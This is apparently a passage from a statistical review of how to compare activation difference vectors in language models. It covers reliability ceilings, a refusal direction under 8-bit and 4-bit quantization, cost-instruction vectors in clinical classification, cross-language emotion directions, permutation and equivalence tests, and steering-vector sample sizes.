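More seriously, low reliability can push a corrected correlation outside the possible range of -1 to 1. Li and Ni correlated their two image-difficulty scores within each of 100 classes of images and divided by reliabilities estimated from two training runs. Some of these estimates were close to zero or negative. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

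They also prove that this correction has infinite mean squared error, even when separate runs supply the correlation and the reliabilities. Very small reliability estimates are rare, but they produce very large errors. Each time the estimate halves, values near that size become half as likely, but the squared corrected value doubles. Each halving therefore contributes about the same amount to the mean squared error, and there are infinitely many halvings.

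Clipping impossible values to 1 does not help much. In simulations with 50 items, a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, the clipped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 without correction. An estimator built from covariances between different runs, related to the cross-half formula, was undefined or outside the possible range in 48% to 68% of runs at low reliability. Li and Ni correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by upper confidence bounds, which deliberately makes the correction too small. With 500 items, this reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.048, but with 50 items the method usually made no correction.

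For difference vectors, whether the correction is stable depends on the effective dimension as well as the reliability. In Varshney's simulation with 4,096 equally varying dimensions, the split-half cosine of 0.22 had a standard deviation of only 0.014, so dividing by it would be safe. With 64 dimensions and a cosine of 0.16, the standard deviation was 0.122, and roughly one estimate in ten would be negative. Real activations often have an effective dimension below 100, and in those cases a low split-half cosine is a reason not to apply the correction.

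### The test at 8 and 4 bits

Varshney rounded the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 8 bits (INT8) and to 4 bits (INT4) and recomputed the refusal direction in each version from the same 89 prompts per class. The split-half cosines below are averages over 200 random splits.

| | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error in the weights | 0.6% | 10.7% |
| Cosine with the full-precision direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
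| Split-half cosine in the quantized model | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Split-half cosine in the full-precision model | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |

Varshney counts a direction as rotated if its cosine with the full-precision direction is more than two standard deviations below the split-half cosine measured in the quantized model. For INT4, the standard deviation over splits was 0.0052, which puts the threshold at 0.9699. The cosine of 0.9647 is below it, so Varshney concludes that the direction rotated. At INT8, the cosine is far above the threshold, so the test detected no rotation, but it cannot detect a drop of less than about 0.01.

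The split-half cosine has to come from the quantized model because rounding can make the activations noisier. The quantized activation for a prompt is the full-precision activation plus an error that depends on the prompt. Any part of this error that is the same for all prompts cancels when the researcher subtracts the class means. If the average error differs between the two classes, it moves the true direction, which is the rotation Varshney is looking for. The remaining variation from prompt to prompt adds sampling noise, which lowers the cosine without rotating the true direction.

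If rounding had added a lot of noise, the split-half cosine in the INT4 model would have dropped too, perhaps to 0.965, and there would have been no evidence of a rotation. In fact it was only 0.0022 lower than at full precision, while the cosine between the two models was 0.0178 below the full-precision value. Extra noise is therefore too small to explain the result. (Varshney argues that quantization must always add noise, but at INT8 the split-half cosine was very slightly higher than at full precision.)

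The standard deviation over splits also has to be measured on real data. It was 0.0052 in the INT4 model but only 0.0006 in the simulation with the same n, d and ρ. A low effective dimension would explain this difference. With normally distributed errors, the gap between the split-half cosine and 1 has a standard deviation of about √(2/d_eff) times its mean. The mean gap was 0.0197, so a standard deviation of 0.0052 corresponds to an effective dimension of about 30 instead of 1,536. If Varshney had taken the standard deviation from the simulation, the threshold would have been much too strict.

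### Errors from the same prompts

The INT8 cosine of 0.9999 is higher than the reliability ceiling of about 0.991, which assumes that the two vectors have independent errors. The Spearman–Brown formula gives reliabilities of about 0.991 from the split-half cosines of 0.9827 and 0.9825, and correcting the INT8 cosine for them would give 1.009. The ceiling does not apply here because both vectors come from the same 89 prompts per class, so an unrepresentative prompt shifts both in nearly the same direction.

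To see how much this matters, suppose the two vectors have equal lengths and equal κ, and let c be the true cosine and s the correlation between their errors. On average the errors then add to the inner product as well as to the lengths:

raw cosine ≈ (c + 2s/κ)/(1 + 2/κ)

When the errors are independent, s is 0 and the cosine shrinks by the usual amount. When the errors are fully shared, s is 1 and two vectors with the same true direction have a cosine of exactly 1 at any sample size. The cosine is also 1 in this case if neither model has a real effect, because both vectors consist of the same noise.

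For vectors built from the same prompts, the cosine expected without rotation is therefore between the full-sample ceiling and 1. Varshney's threshold is lower than that because it is derived from the split-half value of 0.980 rather than the full-sample ceiling of 0.991. The lower threshold makes the test insensitive to small rotations but strengthens the INT4 finding. Calibrating the test would require an estimate of how much of the noise the two models share, which Varshney did not make.

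The estimated INT4 rotation changes little whether the two models' sampling errors are independent or shared. If the errors were independent, the corrected cosine would be 0.9647/0.9906, or 0.974, which is an angle of 13 degrees. If they were completely shared, the true cosine would be 0.964, or 15 degrees. Even at 15 degrees, a steering vector from the full-precision model would have 96% of its length along the INT4 model's refusal direction.

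Researchers can avoid the problem by using different prompts in each model. Kutlu requires separate captions when comparing two language models on the same scenes, and Li and Ni take their two measures from separate training runs. A researcher could compute the full-precision direction from one half of the prompts and the quantized direction from the other half, then compare the cosine between them with the split-half values. The cross-half formula also includes the cosine with the halves swapped, so it uses all the prompts. This method is less precise than using the same prompts in both models, which cancels shared noise and makes very small rotations easier to detect.

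The INT4 result comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one pair of prompt collections and simulated quantization of the weights alone. Deployed systems use other rounding schemes and may also quantize activations, so the angle could easily differ in those systems.

### What the published 0.996 supports

Varshney writes that the sample size behind the 0.996 is unreported, but Chhabra and Khalili describe using 128 prompts per class to find the direction. The value of ρ is still unknown for Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, so Varshney extrapolates in two ways from the highest value measured in Qwen. Keeping ρ at 61.3 gives κ = 118 for 128 prompts, a split-half cosine of 0.967 and a reliability of 0.983. Keeping the separation per dimension constant gives κ = 313, a split-half cosine of 0.987 and a reliability of 0.994.

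The published cosine is above all four values, so it is no evidence of a rotation. It is presumably that high because Chhabra and Khalili used the same prompts in both models. Varshney questions whether it is evidence of preservation, and warns that with 512 or more prompts the second extrapolation would put the split-half cosine above 0.996.

This seems too pessimistic. Independent noise only lowers a cosine, so it cannot make two different directions look alike. Shared noise can, but only to the extent that the vectors consist of noise. In the formula above, the lowest true cosine compatible with a given raw cosine comes from fully shared errors, where

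1 − true cosine = (1 − raw cosine)(1 + 2/κ)

With κ = 118, a raw cosine of 0.996 implies a true cosine of at least 0.9959, or an angle of at most about five degrees. For the true cosine to be as low as 0.9, κ would have to be about 0.08, which with 128 prompts means a ρ of 1.6. Varshney's lowest ρ in Qwen was 33. So unless the refusal direction is far weaker in Llama-2-7B than in Qwen, 8-bit and 4-bit quantization barely changed it. An angle of five degrees would still be too large to call the original and quantized directions identical.

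## Cost instructions to a medical classifier judged against a split-half ceiling

A cosine near the reliability ceiling can indicate a problem if the two vectors were supposed to point in opposite directions. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to classify patients' diabetes risk as HIGH or LOW. They told the models how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm, or the reverse. Raising the cost of a missed diagnosis should push a model towards HIGH, and raising the cost of a false alarm should push it towards LOW. In Llama-3.1-70B, both changes shifted the activations in largely the same direction.

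### Two instructions that should oppose each other

The patients are 768 women from a public dataset. Each prompt lists eight attributes, such as age and blood glucose, states how the cost of a missed diagnosis compares with the cost of a false alarm, and asks for a one-word answer. The ratio of the first cost to the second takes 11 values, which are 1:1, 2:1, 3:1, 5:1, 10:1, 20:1 and the last five reversed.

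Decision theory determines how the model should respond to the stated costs. According to *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), someone who wants to minimise expected cost should act when the probability of illness exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Changing the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost from 2:1 to 20:1 lowers this threshold from 33% to 5%, so the model should lean more towards HIGH. Changing it from 1:2 to 1:20 raises the threshold from 67% to 95%, so the model should lean more towards LOW.

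Liu and colleagues computed one difference vector for each change, using the activation at the last token of the prompt:

**d**_miss = μ(20:1) − μ(2:1)

**d**_alarm = μ(1:20) − μ(1:2)

where μ is the mean over patients. Both vectors are prompt-induced shifts, but the baseline is a milder cost instruction instead of no instruction. This keeps the effect of the cost sentence itself out of both vectors. (Adding the sentence with equal costs moved all four models towards LOW.)

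If the activations encoded only the trade-off, the cosine between the two vectors would be close to −1. If they encoded only the size of the number in the prompt, the cosine would be close to the reliability ceiling, because both changes replace a 2 with a 20.

Liu and colleagues split the patients into five groups and computed the vectors from four of them (about 614 patients), keeping the fifth for testing. They first rescaled every coordinate by its standard deviation across the four prompts. To estimate the ceiling, they measured split-half cosines within these 614 patients, separately for **d**_miss and **d**_alarm.

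### A cosine of 0.8

In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, the cosine between **d**_miss and **d**_alarm stayed close to the ceiling through the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. It never came near −1. (With 8,192 dimensions, 0.8 is more than 70 standard deviations above zero under the isotropic null, but nobody doubted that the vectors were related.)

Liu and colleagues report that a shared component made up 68% to 94% of the response to cost magnitude. They scale both vectors to length 1, then take half their sum as the shared part and half their difference as the part specific to each side. The squared lengths of these parts are (1 + cosine)/2 and (1 − cosine)/2, so a cosine of 0.8 means that 90% of the squared length is shared. But they don't give a formula for their percentages, which would correspond to cosines of 0.36 to 0.88 if they are shares of squared length, or 0.64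 to 0.99 if they are shares of the two lengths added together. The second range fits the reported cosines better.

The drop to 0.8 is probably too large to be sampling noise. If only a tenth of the squared length of a typical patient's shift were common to all patients, the expected split-half cosine with 307 patients in each half would still be 0.97. The common share would have to be only a hundredth for the expected cosine to fall to 0.76.

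The split-half cosine is slightly too low as a ceiling here, because **d**_miss and **d**_alarm come from twice as many patients as each half and share some of their errors. Both effects are small when the split-half cosine is near 1.

Measuring reliability separately for each vector is good practice because one instruction may have a weaker or less consistent effect than the other. If the reliabilities were 0.98 and 0.60, the ceiling would be 0.77, and a researcher who had measured only the first reliability would mistake a cosine of 0.77 for a real difference. Diedrichsen and Shahbazi (2024), in *Bayesian inference for correlations between brain activity patterns*, likewise give each pattern its own shrinkage factor. They point out that estimating how similar two noisy patterns really are is hard, even though it is easy to show that they are more similar than chance. *Hierarchical encoding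 of natural sound mixtures in ferret auditory cortex* uses a separate reliability for each response when correcting the correlation between responses to mixed sounds and responses to their components. All the correlations in that formula come from single repetitions, which avoids the mismatch in sample size.

### What remains after subtraction

If the activations encode the trade-off at all, the evidence should be in the difference between the two vectors. But subtracting two nearly identical vectors leaves mostly estimation error. To see why, scale both measured vectors to length 1 and call their raw cosine k. If each has reliability R, a share R of its squared length is signal and 1 − R is error. The difference between the vectors has a squared length of 2 − 2k. Independent errors add up, even when we subtract the vectors, so 2(1 − R) of this is error and the remaining 2(R − k) is signal.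 The reliability of the difference is therefore

(R − k)/(1 − k)

With R = 0.98, this is 0.90 when the raw cosine is 0.80, 0.33 when the cosine is 0.97, and zero when the cosine reaches the ceiling of 0.98. The value falls because subtraction removes the signal the vectors share but none of their independent error.

Psychologists have the same problem with changes in test scores, and *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives an equivalent formula. *The reliability paradox* explains that researchers usually subtract a baseline because they expect it to correlate strongly with the other measurement, but the difference is least reliable when that correlation is strong. The formula is somewhat pessimistic for the clinical vectors, because both use the same patients and the errors they share as a result partly cancel.

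Liu and colleagues tested the remainder on held-out patients. They projected each patient's activations onto the difference between the two unit vectors and computed the AUROC, the probability that an activation from a prompt with a 20 scores higher than one from a prompt with a 2. The AUROC should be about 0.5 for both kinds of cost if the remainder is only noise, but above 0.5 for missed diagnoses and below 0.5 for false alarms if it is real. They report that components specific to each side appear around layer 31, where the model's answer also becomes fully readable from the activations.

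Requiring the two AUROCs to fall on opposite sides of 0.5 is useful when the reliabilities differ. With reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.60, subtracting one estimate of a direction from another doesn't fully remove that direction. It still accounts for about a tenth of the remainder's squared length, which would push both AUROCs the same way.

But passing the test shows only that the two vectors really differ, and the difference need not concern cost. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, and no coordinate is positive in one and negative in the other. Their difference is (0.2, −0.6), and their inner products with it are 0.2 and −0.2. Any two distinct vectors of equal length have inner products of opposite sign with their difference. The difference in the clinical study could come simply from the 20 appearing next to different words.

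One could instead compute **d**_miss − **d**_alarm separately in each half of the patients and take the inner product of the two results, as *Representational models* recommends for distances between brain activity patterns. This would measure the size of the real difference, but not what it means.

Liu and colleagues also used the vector for one kind of cost to rank held-out prompts about the other. If the vectors encode the trade-off, the ranking should reverse, giving an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROCs were between 0.65 and 1.00, so the ranking never reversed. This rules out vectors dominated by the trade-off, but not vectors with a smaller trade-off component. If we write the two vectors as **n** + **t** and **n** − **t**, where **n** is the shared component and **t** is the trade-off component at right angles to it, the ranking reverses only if **t** is longer than **n**. When the cosine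 between the two vectors is 0.8, **t** is a third as long as **n**.

### The numeral, the imbalance or the cost

The number itself is the obvious candidate for the shared part. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity" and compared the activations. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, the difference between the logarithms of two numbers explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distance between their activations, while the plain difference explained 14% to 32%. Going from 2 to 20 should therefore shift the activation about as far as going from 50 to 500, even when the prompt doesn't mention costs.

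Other work suggests this is general. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found individual neurons that track the size of a number in all 17 models tested, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) recovered the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's activations almost perfectly on artificial examples, but much less precisely on scientific text. However, Cacioli measured the activation at the number, and the clinical vectors come from the end of the prompt, where the signal may have changed.

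The shared part could also be the size of the inequality between the costs. Ratios of 20:1 and 1:20 are both more unequal than 2:1 and 1:2, and a model could represent this without using the direction of the inequality. To help separate the explanations, one extra contrast could change an irrelevant number, such as whether the clinic has 2 or 20 rooms. Another could describe the inequality without digits, as "slightly worse" or "far worse".

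The models' answers are more direct evidence of whether they used the trade-off. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of HIGH over LOW when the number in the instruction rises from 2 to 20, first for missed diagnoses, where the change should be positive, and then for false alarms, where it should be negative. Variant A shortens the original sentence, and variant B reads "A missed diagnosis is 20-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert".

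| Model | Original wording | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.71, −0.24 | +0.18, +0.04 | −0.14, −0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +0.46, −0.67 | +0.15, +0.26 | −1.45, +0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07, +0.12 | +0.33, +0.22 | +0.14, +0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.27, +0.27 | +0.12, +0.04 | −0.42, −0.51 |

In nine of the 12 cases, a larger number moved the answer in the same direction regardless of which error it made more costly. Only the two larger models, with the original wording, moved in the correct direction for both errors. Models can use costs in at least one other task, emergency triage, where *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* inferred cost ratios from models' decisions and found that these ratios moved in step with those in the prompt.

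For Llama-3.1-70B with the original wording, the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.8, but the answers moved in opposite directions. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' view that both the activations and the answers show a response to magnitude that ignores direction. The vectors can be similar while the answers diverge because the answer depends only on the part of the activation that affects the model's output. If the output responds roughly linearly, the shared part **n** contributed +0.24 to both changes, and **t** contributed +0.48 to one and −0.48 to the other. Since **t** is a third as long as **n**, the output would be about six times as sensitive to it per unit of length. A high cosine between the two vectors is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the trade-off.

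### Reliability over patients and over wordings

The split-half ceiling measures whether a vector would be the same with other patients. Every patient's prompt contains the same cost sentence, so any effect of its wording appears in both halves and counts as signal. The ceiling can therefore be close to 1 even if a paraphrase of the sentence would produce a very different vector.

Suppose the vector for one wording is **d** + **w** + **e**, where **d** is common to all wordings, **w** is specific to this one, and **e** is the error from sampling patients. Adding patients shrinks **e** but does not change **w**. If **w** is as long as **d** and the **w** of different wordings are unrelated, the split-half cosine over patients approaches 1, while the cosine between two wordings approaches 0.5. Averaging the vector over three wordings would raise its reliability over wordings to 0.75, whereas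 adding patients cannot raise it above 0.5.

Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond classical metrics* that the reliability of physiological measurements depends on what the researcher wants to generalise over. A factor is fixed if the conclusions apply only to the conditions tested, and random if those conditions stand for a larger set. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* about brain studies, where variation between subjects does not justify conclusions about new stimuli. In the clinical case, patients correspond to subjects and wordings to stimuli, and the ceiling treats the wording as fixed.

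The effect on the model's answers can change sign with the wording. For Qwen-2.5-32B, raising the cost of a missed diagnosis changed the log-odds by +0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.48) with the original wording and by −1.45 (−1.49 to −1.41) with variant B. Both intervals are narrow because they cover only the variation between patients. Treating the three wordings as a sample gives an average of −0.28 with a standard error of about 0.6, so the direction of the effect is unknown for an untested wording.

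Answers can change more than activations do, so this does not prove that the vectors depend on wording as strongly as the answers do. But Braun found cosines as low as 0.07 between steering vectors built from the same data with different prompt formats.

A better ceiling for the clinical vectors would vary both the patients and the wording of the instruction. A researcher could compute **d**_miss from half the patients with one wording and from the other half with another, and do the same for **d**_alarm. If the two versions of each vector had a cosine of about 0.8 in the later layers, **d**_miss and **d**_alarm would differ no more than paraphrases of the same instruction do.

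## Emotion directions in two languages tested against chance and against identity

A cosine can be far above chance and still clearly below what two estimates of the same direction would give, so it needs to be tested against both. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, ran both tests on emotion directions in Polish, English and French. They fitted these directions to word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) rather than taking differences between a language model's activations, but the same reasoning applies to activation differences.

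### Seven cosines between languages

Sikora and colleagues used 13,541 English words, 3,584 Polish words and 993 French words. People had rated the words for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how exciting or agitating) and, in Polish and English only, dominance (how much in control). The embeddings of the three languages share one space, in which a word and its translation should lie close together.

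For each language and rating, coordinate j of the direction is proportional to r_j/s_j, where r_j is the correlation between that coordinate and the rating across words, and s_j is the coordinate's standard deviation. If the ratings took only two values, this would be the difference vector between high-rated and low-rated words, with each coordinate divided by its variance.

Sikora and colleagues report 95% intervals for the cosines. Each interval is symmetric around the measured cosine on a transformed scale, so the cosines below can be calculated from the intervals.

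| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.88 (0.87 to 0.89) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.82) | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) |
| English and French | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.80) | 0.69 (0.64 to 0.73) | – |
| Polish and French | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.75) | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74) | – |

### Shuffling the ratings

To test against chance, Sikora and colleagues keep the word vectors fixed and shuffle the ratings among the words, separately in each language. They then refit both directions and compute their cosine, repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times. Shuffling breaks any link between words and ratings, so the two refitted directions are independent and their cosines average zero.

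This null doesn't require an estimate of the effective dimension, because each shuffled direction is a random mixture of the real word vectors and the spread of the cosines already reflects how unevenly the embeddings vary. Adding more data doesn't narrow that spread, as with shuffled steering pairs.

In all seven comparisons, p was below 0.001, so none of the 1,000 shuffles reached the real cosine. Sikora and colleagues infer too much when they take a small p-value to mean that the two languages recover the same affective dimension, because two different ratings could also pass this test. English valence and Polish dominance would probably have a cosine well above this null, because people tend to rate pleasant words as high in dominance. Cosines between mismatched ratings would show how much of the agreement is specific to valence.

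### Shuffling the languages

To test against identity, Sikora and colleagues standardise the ratings within each language and pool the two word lists. They then shuffle the language labels, keeping the group sizes fixed, and fit one direction per group. If the languages don't differ, the real groups are equivalent to a random split of the pool. The null cosines are therefore close to the reliability ceiling for groups of those sizes, which is itself close to 1. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a cosine at or below the real one.

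Sikora and colleagues show the results of this test only as plots, without p-values. But they interpret the difference between the two directions in all seven comparisons, and their procedure is to do this only when the difference is significant.

Factors other than emotion can also cause a low p-value here. Sikora and colleagues warn that the lists contain different words, so the words are only approximately exchangeable between languages. The fitted direction depends on which words are in the list, even if the same rule turns a word's vector into its rating in both languages. When they looked for words that lie along the differences, they found several clusters made up of Polish towns, American counties or Québécois surnames.

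The unequal group sizes are also a problem. 93% of the pooled English and French words are English, so the small shuffled group is mostly English too. The null then measures the reliability of a direction computed from 993 mostly English words. If French ratings are noisier, the real cosine will fall below this null even when the true directions are identical. Comparing the cosine with a ceiling computed from split halves of each language separately would avoid this.

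Noise also affects the comparison between valence and arousal. Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared and that arousal differs more. The cosines support this for English and Polish, but the two ratings have overlapping intervals for English and French and equal cosines for Polish and French. The lower values for French may partly reflect its short word list.

### One cosine, four outcomes

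The two tests depend on different properties of the data. The threshold for chance depends mostly on the effective dimension, and the threshold for identity mostly on reliability. The same raw cosine can therefore reject both nulls, either one or neither. For a cosine of 0.30:

| Effective dimension | Reliability of each vector | Above chance? | Below identity? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
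| 1,000 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | The directions overlap in part |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | Yes | No | They are related and could be the same |
| 10 | 0.95 | No | Yes | They differ and could be unrelated |
| 10 | 0.30 | No | No | The data settle nothing |

About 5% of random cosines exceed 0.05 with 1,000 effective dimensions, and 0.52 with ten. If the true directions are identical, the expected cosine is 0.95 in the first and third rows and 0.30 in the other two.

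The emotion directions appear to belong in the first row. Neither p-value measures how much the directions overlap, because with thousands of words even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The corrected cosine is the better measure of overlap.

### Shuffling prompts and steering pairs

Suppose one vector is a prompt-induced shift, computed from prompts with and without an instruction, and the other is a steering vector, computed from pairs of positive and negative answers. To test their cosine similarity against chance, a researcher would randomly swap the "with" and "without" labels within each prompt and, independently, the "positive" and "negative" labels within each answer pair. The researcher would then recompute everything that depends on the labels, keeping the activations, pairing, layer and token position fixed.

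Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, show why the last step matters. They asked models to play 75 social roles on five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to bodies such as the World Bank, and subtracted the mean activation for the small-scale roles from that for the large-scale ones. In Qwen3-8B, the roles' positions along this vector had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their levels. But when Qin and colleagues rebuilt the vector from shuffled labels each time, the ordering was not significant. In thousands of dimensions, a difference vector separates the groups used to build it almost regardless of how someone chose them. (Tests on held-out subject areas do support the ordering.)

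This test has little power when the contrasts are consistent, because the shuffled vectors still point in roughly the same direction as the real ones or the opposite direction, as in the sycophancy study. In the extreme case, each shuffled cosine equals the real cosine or its negative. With several behaviours, a researcher can instead leave the vectors intact and shuffle which instruction is paired with which steering vector.

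A researcher would test against identity by pooling the prompt pairs with the answer pairs and shuffling which dataset each pair belongs to. This works only if the pairs are exchangeable when the directions are the same, and pairs with different formats are not. Suppose the two vectors are **c** + **f**₁ and **c** + **f**₂, where **c** is the concept and **f**₁ and **f**₂ are the effects of the two formats, all equally long and at right angles to each other. Their cosine is 0.5. But each shuffled group contains both formats in about equal numbers, so both shuffled vectors are close to **c** + (**f**₁ + **f**₂)/2 and their cosine is near 1. The test correctly rejects identity, but the two vectors differ only because of format.

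Pooling individual activations instead of pairs can cause the opposite error. In UniAR, the gap between happy pictures and happy sentences is 53 times the gap between happy and sad pictures. If a researcher shuffles the picture and sentence labels, one group will by chance have a larger share of pictures among its happy examples than among its sad ones. With 100 examples of each kind, this imbalance is typically about five percentage points. It adds an error to the group's happy–sad difference that is about 2.7 times as long as the difference between happy and sad pictures (0.05 × 53). The other group has the same error with the opposite sign, so the shuffled cosines could be far below 1 or even negative, and the test would miss real differences. Shuffling whole pairs avoids this because the gap between pictures and sentences cancels within each pair. For unpaired data, the researcher can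 subtract each dataset's mean first.

Ehara (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, corrects a related problem in a test that compares how widely two words' embeddings scatter across contexts. If the two sets of embeddings lie in different directions, a shuffled group spans both and looks broader than either. Ehara reflects one set so that the mean directions coincide before shuffling. For one set of word pairs, this lowered the false positive rate from 4.0% to 2.67%, or from 12 to 8 of 300 pairs. The drop is small, and the rate didn't change in most of the other sets, so the case for the correction is mainly geometric.

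### Shuffling within sentences

When the data have a known structure, a researcher can use a restricted permutation, which shuffles labels only among exchangeable items. In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a speech model say eight sentences in 80 requested styles, such as high pitch or a hesitant tone. They kept 590 recordings and played each one back to the model. They subtracted each sentence's mean activations from those of its recordings, then projected the results onto 16 dimensions. Pairs of recordings with different sentences but the same requested style had an average cosine of 0.285.

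The null distribution comes from shuffling the style labels within each sentence 1,000 times. Each shuffle kept the recordings, their sentences, and each sentence's set of labels, so the null preserves any effect of the wording. The shuffled cosines averaged 0.017, with a 95th percentile of 0.031. None reached the observed 0.285, so p = 1/1001.

The labels have to be shuffled independently in each sentence to break the link between style and activations. If one shuffle were used for all eight sentences, "hesitant" might become "high pitch" everywhere, but recordings that shared a label would still share one, and the average cosine would not change.

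The right restriction on shuffling depends on what else could produce the similarity. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pictures of written words cluster by meaning. One control shuffled category labels only among words of similar length, so the null retained any similarity due to length.

A permutation test needs to keep repeated items together. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) exchanged activations between 12 pairs of simulated survey respondents, with 20 questions per pair. Answers from the same pair share its peculiarities, so Robbani reversed the signs of all 20 of a pair's effects together. That leaves 2¹² = 4,096 possible arrangements instead of 2²⁴⁰. If 100 prompts come from ten templates, a researcher should swap the labels of all prompts from the same template together.

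### Choosing the best of many layers

Researchers often compute a cosine at every layer and report the highest. The more layers they try, the higher the best cosine will be by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, account for this by repeating the selection in a permutation test. They compare two models' activations on the same inputs, using various similarity scores. In each permutation, they shuffle which input in one model is paired with which in the other, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the maximum. The maximum from the correctly paired inputs has to exceed these shuffled maxima.

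They apply the same permutation at every layer. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores tend to be high or low together. Separate permutations would make the layers independent, which would usually raise the null maxima and make the test too strict. For two difference vectors, the same label swaps should apply at all layers. Layers with a much lower effective dimension than the others will dominate the maximum unless the researcher also divides each cosine by the standard deviation of its own layer's null.

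Selection can inflate a correlation substantially. Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads for the one where distances between demographic groups best matched the differences in their survey answers. With shuffled groups, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the kind of group. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head scored 0.45, which was significant (p = 0.0155). But when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32. Using the null distribution of the maximum corrects the p-value for selection, but it doesn't correct the inflated correlation.

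A simpler alternative is to compute a p-value for each layer and correct for the number of tests, but this needs many shuffles. If r of B shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1). According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), using r/B instead understates p by about 1/B and can produce zeros, which remain zero after any correction for multiple tests. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, or about 0.001. A Bonferroni correction for 80 layers requires p ≤ 0.05/80 = 0.000625, so no layer could pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false discoveries, is more lenient but is also constrained by the smallest possible p-value. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), at least 16 of 96 tests had to reach that minimum before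 any could count as significant. Fixing one layer or one summary statistic in advance, as *Excess Separability* (2026) does, removes the need to correct across layers.

Gröger and colleagues also turn the null into a scale. If τ is the 95th percentile of the null, the calibrated score is

max((observed − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

which is 0 for anything within the range of chance and 1 for perfect similarity. In their data, the correlation between a common similarity score and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, so much of the apparent convergence between larger models came from their width and depth.

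For noisy difference vectors, the upper end of this scale is too high. If τ is 0.26 and the reliability ceiling is 0.60, two estimates of the same direction would score only about 0.46. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with the ceiling would raise their score to 1.

### Showing that two directions are the same

Failing to reject identity may only mean that the data are noisy. In the second row of the table of outcomes, for example, the test fails to reject identity at a cosine of 0.30 because both vectors are unreliable.

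In an equivalence test, the researcher declares a margin in advance, takes a difference at least that large as the null hypothesis, and claims equivalence only if the data reject it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, explains the standard version, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original and found none with a declared margin.

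Showing equivalence can take a surprisingly large sample. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of a model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems, even if the true difference is zero, and halving the margin would quadruple that number.

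Identical directions have a cosine of 1, the maximum, so only one of the two tests matters. With a margin of 0.1, the lower end of the 90% interval for the corrected cosine must be above 0.9, which rules out angles of more than 26 degrees.

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a loss margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one the data support. For a cosine, this amounts to reporting the lower end of the interval.

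Two directions can be equivalent within a margin and still differ significantly. The interval for the cosine between the English and Polish valence directions is 0.87 to 0.89. If a researcher had decided in advance to treat any cosine above 0.85 as the same direction for practical purposes, these two would qualify, although the test against identity apparently rejects the hypothesis that they are identical.

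## Sample size and bootstrap intervals in steering vectors for 36 behaviours

The number of prompt pairs needed for a steering vector depends on the behaviour. Braun measured this in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behaviour, such as seeking power or preferring small immediate rewards. About 150 pairs seemed enough for most of them. But Braun compared each vector with a reference that included the same pairs, which makes the vectors look more stable than they are. The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around a cosine, also reuses data, and its intervals for a positive cosine tend to be too low.

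### Convergence to a 500-pair reference

For each behaviour, Braun averaged the differences over 500 pairs to get a reference vector. Braun then drew 15 of these pairs at random, built a vector from them, and computed its cosine with the reference. Braun did this 25 times, then repeated the procedure with 30 pairs, 45 pairs and so on up to 150. In most datasets, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

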